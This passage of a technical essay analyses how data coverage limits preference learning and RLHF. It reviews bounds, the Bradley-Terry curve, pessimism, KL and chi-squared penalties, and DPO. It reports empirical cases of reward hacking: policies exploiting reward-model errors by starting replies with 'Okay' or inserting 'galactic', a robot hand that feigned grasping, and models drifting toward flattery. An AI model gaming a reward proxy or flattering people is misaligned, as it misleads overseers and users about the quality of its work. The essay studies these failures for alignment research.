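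Their lower bounds show that this can be a real disadvantage. If the reward may depend on the entire run, the unavoidable worst-case shortfall is at least proportional to $\sqrt{(C_{\text{tr}}-1)/N}$ when the number of comparisons $N$ is large. In the coin-flip case, suppose that every run has a reward of 1/2 except the one that always takes the first action, which may be slightly better or worse. With rewards between 0 and 1, the constants in the proof imply that no learner can guarantee an average shortfall below 0.01 with fewer than about 27 million comparisons.

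Restricting the reward to a sum over steps doesn't necessarily help. In another of Zhan and colleagues' constructions, only the last two steps matter, and either action 1 earns a point at both steps or action 2 does. Half of the logged runs take action 1 and then action 2, and the other half do the reverse. Every logged run earns one point in either case, so each label is equally likely to favor either run, and more labels add no information. The best run earns two points by repeating the rewarded action, but the learner can't tell which action to repeat. The per-step ratio is only 2, and a reward label on either step would show which action earns the points.

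In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) identify conditions that rule out this example. The example's data source coordinates the last two actions so that errors about them always cancel. A Markov policy can't do that because it chooses each action from the current state alone. It would sometimes take action 1 twice and sometimes action 2 twice, and labels on those runs would reveal the better action. For summed rewards and data from a Markov policy, Jia and colleagues prove that a squared error grows by at most about $H^3$ times the per-step ratio, leaving out constants and logarithms. With a ratio of 2, that factor is 16,000 instead of about a million for 20 steps, and 128,000 instead of about a trillion for 40 steps.

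This result helps less with language models. Jia and colleagues note that when the state is the full text so far, the last state contains the whole trajectory, so per-step coverage is the same as trajectory coverage. The same is true for an agent that conditions on its complete transcript. The better bound would apply if a short description of the current situation, such as the files and permissions available, contained everything relevant to later actions and rewards.

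Ren and Xie (2026) obtain a similarly favorable result for summed rewards in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* Their pessimistic learner needs coverage of only one good policy. However, when each label is a numerical score for a whole run of $H$ steps, the number of runs needed grows as $H^4$, compared with a known lower bound of $H^3$ for rewards at every step. For 20 steps, that is a factor of 20. With comparisons, the number of runs needed has the same main dependence on $H$, with additional constants from the preference curve.

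The favorable result no longer holds when one failed step ruins the run. Ren and Xie prove that such "all-success" goals can require about $2^H$ scored runs, even if the per-step ratio is at most 2 and actions have predictable effects. For 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,144 runs to bring the average shortfall below 1/8. Many safety requirements have this form. For example, one leaked password makes a run unacceptable. However, the proof relies on data in which almost every run fails, so the labels rarely carry information. An agent that acts safely 99% of the time at each step, independently, would complete 20 steps safely in about 82% of runs. Its failures would usually involve a single bad step, which should be much easier to identify.

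### The size of the gap

Both Zhu and colleagues' bound and Zhan and colleagues' guarantee contain a factor for the slope of the preference curve. Where the curve is steep, a small change in the reward gap noticeably changes how often labelers prefer each response. Where it is flat, even a large change has almost no effect. For the Bradley–Terry model, the inverse slope at a gap of $t$ is

$$\kappa(t)=\frac{1}{\sigma'(t)}=2+e^t+e^{-t}.$$

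| Reward gap | Chance that the worse response wins | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 12% | 9.5 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 57 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 22,028 |

If labelers compare the same two responses $m$ times, the variance of the estimated gap is about $\kappa/m$. A standard error of 1 therefore takes about 10 comparisons at a gap of 2 and about 22,000 at a gap of 10. At a gap of 10, it also takes roughly 22,000 comparisons to see the worse response win once. The general guarantees require more comparisons, because the number grows with $\kappa^2$, which is about 91 at a gap of 2 and 485 million at a gap of 10. These figures are very conservative because the guarantees assume that every comparison could fall on the flattest part of the curve. But Jia and colleagues regard exponential growth with the range of rewards as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

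Comparisons between a refusal and working bomb instructions are likely to be one-sided. With a true score gap of 10, the refusal would win all of 100 comparisons 99.5% of the time. That outcome leaves little doubt about which response scores higher, but it gives little information about the size of the gap. Han and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 result that a finite best-fitting set of scores exists only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. If the refusal always wins, no chain leads from the instructions back to the refusal, and widening the gap always improves the fit. In practice, the fitted gap depends on when training stops, any penalty for large scores, and what the reward model learns from other pairs.

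Labeling mistakes cause the opposite error. If labelers choose the wrong answer 1% of the time, the refusal wins about 99% of comparisons however bad the alternative is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 4.6, and collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise without correcting it.

Synthetic data can distort the size of the gap in another way. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider datasets in which one process generates the chosen responses and another independently generates the rejected ones. The score that best fits such data is the natural logarithm of a response's frequency among the chosen divided by its frequency among the rejected. A response ten times as common among the rejected as among the chosen therefore scores about −2.3, whether it is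 mildly rude or helps someone build a weapon.

The order of the rewards is enough to determine a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response. With a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between rewards matters too, because the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If $\beta=1$, a gap of 10 makes the harmful answer about 22,000 times less likely relative to the refusal, while a gap of 4.6 makes it only about 99 times less likely. Labeling mistakes could shrink the gap from 10 to 4.6, which would make harmful answers more than 200 times as common, relative to refusals, as they would be under the true rewards.

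Responses of intermediate quality can make the gap easier to estimate. Suppose four such responses divide a gap of 10 into five steps of 2. By the resistance calculation, about 240 comparisons spread evenly over the five steps give the same precision as 22,000 direct comparisons. This assumes that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that someone can supply the intermediate responses, which might include a partly useful procedure or a refusal that leaks one detail.

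Long runs make the problem worse because their total reward can vary over a wider range. If each of 20 steps can add up to 1 point, the gap between two runs can reach 20, and $\kappa$ is then about 485 million. Zhan and colleagues also analyze comparisons of two actions from the same state, where labelers judge each action by the reward that would follow if the agent then acted optimally. The range that matters is then the difference a single action makes, which may be much smaller. If that difference is 1 point, $\kappa$ is about 5. This method needs no pessimism, but their simplest sufficient condition requires one side of the comparisons to cover every available action, including the bad ones.

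## Why does optimization find the behavior that the data left out?

As noted earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, write this as

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta},$$

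where $Z(x)$ does the rescaling. The preference dataset enters the formula only through $r_\phi$. A score that rests on a thousand comparisons therefore has the same influence as one extrapolated from none.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad response once in a million replies, and no comparison contains it. The reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 5 and every other response a score of 0.

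| $\beta$ | Share of replies that are the bad response | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 21% | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 99.999% | 5.0 |

The learned reward improves all the way down the table, and the shift to bad replies is abrupt. At $\beta=0.5$, someone who reads 20 replies will probably see no bad ones, while at $\beta=0.3$ almost every reply is bad.

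The bad response makes up more than half of the replies once its score lead exceeds $\beta\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is its reference probability. At $\beta=0.3$, the required lead is 4.1 points for a one-in-a-million response and 6.2 points for a one-in-a-billion response. The rarer response is about a thousand times less likely to appear in a sampled dataset, but the reward model has to overrate it by only about 2 more points for it to reach that majority.

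Optimization can make bad responses common even if the reward model doesn't favor them on average. For example, billions of different bad texts might have a combined reference probability of one in a million and scores that scatter independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If everything else scores exactly 0 and $\beta=0.3$, optimization raises these texts' share of the replies to about 21%. The underrated ones disappear, which does no harm, while the most overrated ones become much more common.

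The formula describes where training would end, but real training may stop well short of that point. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, and 100,000 samples from the reference policy have about a 10% chance of including a one-in-a-million response. But if the rare response shares an overrated feature with common ones, reinforcing the common ones gradually makes the rare one more likely. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the highest scorer, can make a response at most $n$ times as likely. With $n=1{,}000$, the one-in-a-million response could make up at most 0.1% of replies.

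### A failure that more data doesn't fix

The example above simply assumed a scoring error. Zhu and colleagues prove that such errors can persist however large the dataset is, even when the reward really is a weighted sum of known features. Their construction has one prompt and four abstract actions, whose features happen to match the earlier poison-recipe example:

| Response | Recipe | Polite | True reward |
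|---|---|---|---|
| Polite recipe | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Blunt recipe | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blunt refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The true weights are −1 for a recipe and 0.1 for politeness. (A third feature, always 0, is included only so that the weights can sum to zero.) Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between the polite recipe and the blunt recipe, and only one is between the blunt recipe and the blunt refusal. The best response, the polite refusal, appears in no comparison.

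In the single mixed comparison, the reward gap is 1, so the labeler picks the recipe about 27% of the time. The recipe feature cancels out of all the other comparisons, so this one label determines the sign of its weight. If the labeler picks the recipe, the fitted weight is positive, and a learner that takes the highest-scoring response chooses one of the two recipes. It then loses at least 1 point relative to the polite refusal. The proof multiplies this loss by a 26% chance of the wrong label and a conservative 50% chance that the other estimate is as expected, which gives 0.13. This is rounded down in the theorem, which gives an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. For large datasets, the actual expected loss in this construction is about 0.27.

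A million more comparisons of the two recipes would make the politeness estimate almost perfect but provide no evidence about recipes. Adding mixed comparisons would help quickly. With 11 instead of one, the chance that the recipe wins a majority falls to about 5%, and the expected loss falls with it.

The failure also depends on the true gap between the two responses being small. With a gap of 10, as in the earlier example of working bomb instructions, the single label would almost never be wrong. The theorem is more worrying for faults that labelers consider only slightly worse than the alternative, such as an omitted caveat, because one or two comparisons can easily favor the worse response.

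The same data are good enough for a pessimistic learner, whose loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The two refusals differ only in politeness, and the comparisons between recipes measured the value of politeness very accurately. The learner can therefore find the polite refusal without good evidence about recipes.

### Overoptimization in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured overoptimization that Zhu and colleagues regard as an empirical case of this failure. Tracking the true reward during training normally takes many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons that the gold model labeled, optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies, and recorded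 how the gold score changed.

It rose and then fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constant $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon it turns down. Best-of-$n$ sampling performs best at $d=a/2b$ and has lost its entire gain by $d=a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose this form using values of $n$ up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The same form then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

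More comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same ones didn't help.

Gao and colleagues expect that the fall comes mainly from responses moving outside the proxy's training distribution. They argue that if the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy's score, only more slowly. Noise of that kind therefore can't explain the fall. However, they didn't isolate missing coverage as the cause. With the number of comparisons fixed, larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the reward model's capacity mattered too.

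*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits the curves from methods that skip the separate reward model. The paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the true reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Comparisons then provide no information about responses they leave out, so $M$ comparisons can only help a policy choose among at most $2M$ responses. For a policy within $K$ nats of its reference, they prove that

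$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise this ceiling, though it can still exploit mistakes in the reward model. The logarithm grows slowly. With $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the useful divergence from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the maximum gain by only 37%.

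Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range of dataset sizes, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Growth with $\ln M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, while growth with $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. The slow growth therefore seems well supported, but the explanation for it is less certain. The test prompts were new, so none of the tested responses had appeared in a comparison. Under the theory, choosing among such responses should have gained nothing, but the proxies improved the choice by generalizing.

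Gold-model experiments still treat a reward model as the truth. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead compared reward scores with external benchmarks in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, clinical counseling and creative writing. The counseling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the writing reward model had learned from human preferences between stories. Reward scores kept rising in both runs, but the counseling benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end, and the writing benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Language models grade the counseling benchmark, so it is also a proxy, but the decline also appeared with a different judge.

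The policies' outputs became oddly repetitive. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues also tried adding the missing examples to the data. From responses produced during training, they built about 15,000 pairs in which the chosen reply had none of the exploits they had found and the rejected reply had at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. In a new training run, the score on the counseling benchmark again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new ones that the added pairs hadn't protected against. This was a single attempt, and the old reward model had helped select the chosen replies, so some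 of its other mistakes may have carried over.

### When the density ratio is 72 billion

A coverage bound could in principle rule out such failures in advance, but Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* why it is unlikely to in practice. They read a 2022 training run by Bai and colleagues as showing that the average density ratio between the trained policy and its starting point exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

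With that number as $C_\pi$ and an average squared error of 0.001 on the data, the earlier bound on the error in a policy's average score, $\sqrt{C_\pi e}$, allows the score to be wrong by about 8,500 points. Bringing the bound down to 1 point would require an average squared error of about $10^{-11}$. Ye and colleagues' guarantee for a pessimistic learner is proportional to the square root of the ratio of a coverage coefficient to the number of comparisons. If that coefficient were $e^{25}$, it would take more than two trillion comparisons to bring the bound below 1. Even a bound of 1 would be uninformative, because the guarantee concerns the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed 1.

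Data from another model can be even further from what the model being trained would produce. Ye and colleagues considered using responses from Gemma-7B-it to train Gemma-2B-it and measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two, which corresponds to a typical density ratio of about $10^{198}$.

These numbers show that the bounds are uninformative, but they don't show that the reward model is wrong. Small changes multiply across tokens, so in a 200-token reply like the one in the earlier example, increasing each token's probability by about 13% is enough to give a ratio of $e^{25}$. A consistent change in wording could do that without any new kind of behavior. Ye and colleagues' coefficient depends on how errors in candidate preference functions carry over from the data to the policy's outputs, so, like the feature-based coefficient, it could be much smaller than the density ratio.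 They conclude only that it "probably explodes" in realistic cases. A developer can't tell from the density ratio whether a policy has changed its phrasing or started giving out recipes.

### Errors that more coverage would not cure

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The dataset may have contained too few bad responses with apologies, or the labelers may have liked apologies. Either cause could produce the same scores, but adding more bad responses with apologies would correct the mistake only if the dataset had too few of them.

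Gold-model experiments can't reveal errors in the labels, because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work. With human labelers, the same exponential formula amplifies any bias in the labels. Suppose labelers prefer flattering answers 60% of the time, although these are no better than the others. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. At $\beta=0.1$, that gap multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 58, so if 1% of the reference policy's answers were flattering, 37% of the trained policy's would be. Even perfect coverage of flattery would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise, so the developer needs different labels, perhaps from people with clearer instructions or more time.

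Sometimes labelers can't see the fault. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If a fault is invisible and unrelated to anything labelers like, they choose at random, the fitted gap is close to zero, and training leaves the fault about as common as it was. But extra coverage strengthens the error if the fault accompanies something labelers like, as in the earlier medical answer that was shorter because it left out a caveat.

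Labelers can also disagree for good reasons. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that identifying the types of labeler behind mixed preferences requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise comparisons aren't enough. A single score averages the groups. If 70% of people prefer blunt answers and 30% prefer gentle ones, the fitted scores differ by about 0.85, and optimizing at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of a blunt answer over a gentle one by nearly 5,000. Preferences can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of scores can reproduce that, however many times labelers compare the three.

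Even with accurate and consistent labels, the reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. Suppose that answers improve by 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words and then get worse at the same rate, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. Trained on answers of 100 to 300 words, it learns that longer is better and overrates very long answers. More data from that range won't fix this, however much is added. If the developer adds longer answers, so that lengths are spread evenly from 100 to 500 words, the best fit gives length no weight. The model then stops overrating very long answers, but it also stops rewarding the real improvement from 100 to 300 words.

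Ackermann and colleagues analyze overoptimization in these terms. They assume that the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, and show that even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy then generally give the wrong reward model for later policies. They address this by retraining the reward model without new labels, giving more weight to the comparisons that the current policy would be more likely to produce. In a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold model.

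That result supports their diagnosis less than it seems to. They kept the weights stable by flattening them so strongly that a ratio of $e^{25}$ would become about 1.03. Their method also changes the policy that the KL penalty measures distance from. In a separate test with one random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with two training stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the looser penalty.

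A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect the "Okay" habit. Baldo and colleagues point out that a reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, and the problem arises only when most replies do. A labeler who compares two replies to one patient has no reason to mark either down for starting that way. Baldo and colleagues also tried scoring several turns of the same conversation, where the repetition would be visible, but the benchmark score still rose and then fell.

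## Can pessimism replace examples of bad behavior?

A developer who can't collect every bad response could instead use a pessimistic learner, which discounts scores based on little data. It does this by assuming the lowest reward consistent with the data. If the method works, the learner avoids an unfamiliar bomb-making procedure even though no labeler rated one.

### How the bad responses drop out

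Greedy learners can go wrong even when each of their estimates is right on average. Suppose that 1,000 actions all have a true average reward of 0, and the log contains one noisy reward for each, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of these rewards will typically be about 3.2, and a greedy learner picks the action that received it. Because the same data determine both the errors and the choice, the learner tends to choose actions whose rewards it overestimates. Jin, Yang and Wang call this spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). They distinguish it from intrinsic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data about the good policy itself.

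Their method removes only the spurious correlation. From each estimated reward $\hat r$ it subtracts an allowance for error, $\Gamma$, which must be large enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within its own allowance of the truth. (Learners that gather their own data often add a similar term, to encourage exploration.) Let $\hat y$ be the response with the highest value of $\hat r-\Gamma$, and $y^*$ the good response. Then

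$$r^*(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat y)-\Gamma(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(y^*)-\Gamma(y^*)\;\ge\;r^*(y^*)-2\,\Gamma(y^*).$$

The middle step holds because $\hat y$ has the highest reduced score, and the other two follow from the definition of the allowance. The learner therefore loses at most $2\Gamma(y^*)$, however little data it has on the bad responses. Over several steps, the bound is twice the sum of the allowances along the good policy's path. With 20 steps and an allowance of 0.05 at each, the loss is at most 2.

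Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give a specific allowance for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\Gamma(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $K$ is the number of actions, $N(a)$ is how often action $a$ appears in the log, and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure. An action that never appears gets an estimated reward of 0 and an allowance of 1.

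In the earlier two-armed example, arm A averaged 0.8 over 999 decisions and arm B gave a reward of 1 the only time it appeared. With $\delta=0.001$, subtracting allowances of about 0.06 for A and 2.04 for B gives scores of 0.74 and −1.04. If B had never appeared, it would score −1. To overtake A, B would need to give a reward of 1 about 60 times in a row, although it gives that reward only one time in ten. If A is a refusal and B a working procedure, the learner refuses without having learned anything useful about procedures.

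The number of possible bad actions has little effect on the loss. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for a large enough log of $N$ entries, the loss is at most $2\sqrt{C\ln(2K/\delta)/N}$ with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $1/C$ is the share of the log that contains the good action. Even with the $10^{470}$ possible responses counted earlier, about 436,000 entries would keep the loss below 0.1 if nearly every entry contained the same good response. Preference datasets almost never repeat a whole response that often, so pessimism about text has to rely on features that responses share.

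If one good action made up most of the log, the learner could simply copy the most common action, without estimating rewards. The same paper shows that the expected loss would then shrink exponentially with the size of the log. Pessimism is more useful when the data includes good behavior but other behavior is more common.

### Comparisons need a baseline

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so a response's reward can be low only relative to some reference, and the choice of reference matters a great deal.

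The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues starts from their bound on the error in the fitted weights $\hat\theta$. With high probability, the true weights lie within some distance $f$ of $\hat\theta$, where the matrix $\Sigma_D+\lambda I$ defines distance. For each policy, the algorithm finds the weights in this region that make the policy look worst relative to a baseline feature vector $v$. If $\psi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector, the result is

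$$\hat J(\pi)=(\psi_\pi-v)^\top\hat\theta\;-\;f\sqrt{(\psi_\pi-v)^\top(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}(\psi_\pi-v)}.$$

The algorithm returns the policy with the highest $\hat J$. That policy's loss is at most a constant times the deduction for the good policy, so the bound again contains no term for bad policies.

The four recipes and refusals on which the greedy learner failed illustrate this. Suppose that 9,999 comparisons are between the polite and blunt recipes, and one is between the blunt recipe and the blunt refusal, where the labeler wrongly preferred the recipe. The fitted weights are then +1 for a recipe and +0.1 for politeness. If we set $f=0.05$ for illustration and ignore $\lambda$, the deduction is 0.05 for a difference in politeness and about 5 for a difference in the recipe feature.

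| Response | Fitted score | Pessimistic score, baseline = blunt refusal | Pessimistic score, baseline = blunt recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite recipe | 1.1 | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Blunt recipe | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Blunt refusal | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Polite refusal | 0.1 | 0.05 | −5.9 |

If the baseline is the blunt refusal, the learner ignores the misleading label and chooses the polite refusal, which is the best response. If the baseline is the blunt recipe instead, the learner chooses the polite recipe, and it would do so even if the labeler had judged the mixed comparison correctly, because the two refusals would then score about −4 and −3.9. The theorem still holds, but its bound is now larger than any possible loss.

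Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector as the baseline. Here that would be the blunt recipe, since it appears in every comparison. A pessimistic learner avoids uncertain departures from its baseline, so with a harmful baseline it would avoid refusing.

Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, FREEHAND, extends pessimism beyond linear rewards. It finds the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable, then keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best. For each policy, it calculates the average reward minus that of a reference distribution, using the remaining candidate that makes this difference smallest. It returns the policy for which this worst case is highest.

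With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss relative to any target policy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_{\text{pref}}^2\,\kappa^2\,\ln(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\kappa$ is the inverse of the flattest slope of the preference curve, and $\mathcal N$ is roughly the number of meaningfully different reward functions among the candidates. Since $C_{\text{pref}}$ is 0 when the target is the reference distribution itself, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference, which is why Zhan and colleagues recommend taking the reference from the data.

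That may be a low standard. In the earlier graph example, no comparison linked refusals A and B to procedures C and D. Suppose only the two sets of scores in that table remain as candidates, and the reference is an equal mix of all four responses. Always giving A is 3 points better than the reference under one set of scores and 3 points worse under the other. Giving A and C half the time each is 0.5 points better under both, so FREEHAND returns that policy, and half its replies contain bomb-making instructions. If the unknown gap between refusals and procedures could be large in either direction, the safest policy by this measure always gives procedures as often as the reference does.

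A developer can fix this by using refusals as the reference for dangerous requests, but that choice adds a judgment that isn't in the labels. Or they can collect mixed comparisons, which contain examples of bad behavior. Pessimism can therefore reduce the number of harmful responses a dataset needs, but the developer still has to specify which kind of response is acceptable.

### What else the guarantee depends on

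Zhu et al. and Zhan et al. both assume that the true reward is one of the candidates. Suppose instead that the reward model's features describe only how polite and how detailed a response is, and that the data are 10,000 comparisons on ordinary requests, in which labelers usually prefer detail. Every candidate that fits the labels will reward detail. A detailed bomb-making procedure then gets a high score with only a small deduction for uncertainty, because the reward model represents this new kind of response as a familiar kind of good answer. More comparisons on ordinary requests would make the deduction even smaller.

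A feature for dangerous content would help even if the compared responses never differed in it, because the deduction for it would be large. Language models probably learn something like this feature in pretraining. The theorems assume that it stays distinct enough in a reward model trained mostly on ordinary requests, but that has to be tested empirically.

The allowance also has to be large enough for every response at once. If it is too small for a single overrated response, the policy can learn to produce mostly that response, as in the earlier one-in-a-million example, even if the allowance is correct for all the others. A close average match between uncertainty and error on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence that pessimism will still work under optimization.

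Pessimism doesn't correct biased labels, such as the earlier preference for flattery, because adding comparisons shrinks the deduction without removing the bias. The result also doesn't extend to preferences that no reward function can represent, such as circular ones. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that covering a single good policy isn't enough in that more general setting.

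The good policy itself needs coverage too, on every kind of prompt. For $S$ prompts that share no information, Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the loss by roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N},$$

leaving out logarithms. The second term comes from prompts for which no good response appears in the log. With 100,000 such prompts and a million entries, it is 0.1 even if every logged response is good. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the loss from intrinsic uncertainty. If the dataset contains only curt refusals, a pessimistic learner may keep giving curt refusals to requests that deserved a careful partial answer.

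The remaining difficulty is computational. Zhan and colleagues note that FREEHAND's last step, which searches over policies and for each one searches for the worst candidate reward, is hard in general. They suggest replacing the strict limit on candidate rewards with a penalty term. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and they point instead to existing methods that keep the policy close to its starting point. These methods usually use a KL penalty.

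### Is a KL penalty pessimistic enough?

A KL penalty resembles pessimism because it discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that the penalty's effect depends on which responses training uses to measure it. They assume that the preference data come from the reference policy. Global coverage is the all-policy requirement described earlier, while local coverage limits the density ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model needs only local coverage, but direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons, needs global coverage.

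Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. The reward that DPO implies for a response is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose this implied reward is too low by 0.01 for both of the covered responses. At $\beta=0.1$, each then has only $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of the probability it should have. Because probabilities sum to 1, the remaining 10% or so goes to the third response. The average squared error on the data is only 0.0001, but about one reply in ten is a response that no comparison could have contained.

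The KL divergence of this policy from the reference policy is infinite, but DPO doesn't detect this because it never samples from the policy it is training. Reinforcement learning does sample from it, so the KL penalty would rule out the third response entirely. But real language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so the penalty for a very rare response is large but finite, and a mistaken score can outweigh it.

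Song and colleagues turned this analysis into a method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to DPO. The penalty is measured on the policy's own samples, which need no labels. The researchers tested HyPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to judge the summaries and three random seeds for each result.

| Model size | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO |
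|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO was better on both measures, although Song and colleagues report that full reinforcement learning still had higher win rates. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, its average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but only to 8.09 with HyPO. These experiments suggest that unlabeled samples can limit drift, but none measured harmful replies. A divergence of 49 also still corresponds to a typical density ratio of about $10^{21}$.

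The theory for reinforcement learning has the same weakness. If the reward model's scores lie between −2.5 and 2.5 and $\beta=0.3$, Song and colleagues' result limits the KL divergence to about 17. The exponential formula then allows density ratios up to $e^{5/0.3}$, or about 17 million. For this reason, Song and colleagues conjecture that coverage of one good policy can't give ordinary RLHF a meaningful guarantee.

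*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, a 2025 paper by Wu, Shi and colleagues, appears to contradict this. It proves guarantees for learners that use their estimates directly, with no pessimistic correction. But the goal in that paper is the KL-penalized reward, and the penalty limits how far an optimal policy can move from the reference policy. If rewards span a range of $R$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, a policy that is optimal for any candidate reward makes a response at most $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. Data from the reference policy therefore cover all of those policies up to that factor, which makes a separate pessimistic correction unnecessary.

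This is less reassuring when $\beta$ is small. With a reward range of 5, the factor is 2.7 at $\beta=5$ and 17 million at $\beta=0.3$. A heavily penalized policy can be trained safely with an ordinary reward model, but it can't improve much. To get a large improvement in true reward, a developer has to reduce $\beta$, which removes the coverage that the penalty provided.

### Penalties that grow with the density ratio

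Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty but rely mainly on an added penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average density ratio instead of the average of its logarithm. The added penalty is therefore largest where errors on the data can grow most. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is a density ratio.

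When the ratio is large, it then grows roughly linearly with the score instead of exponentially. In the earlier example, a KL penalty with $\beta=0.3$ let a mistaken score of 5 raise a bad response from one in a million replies to 95%. The chi-squared method with the same $\beta$ makes the response only about 15 times as common, or 15 in a million, without needing an example of it.

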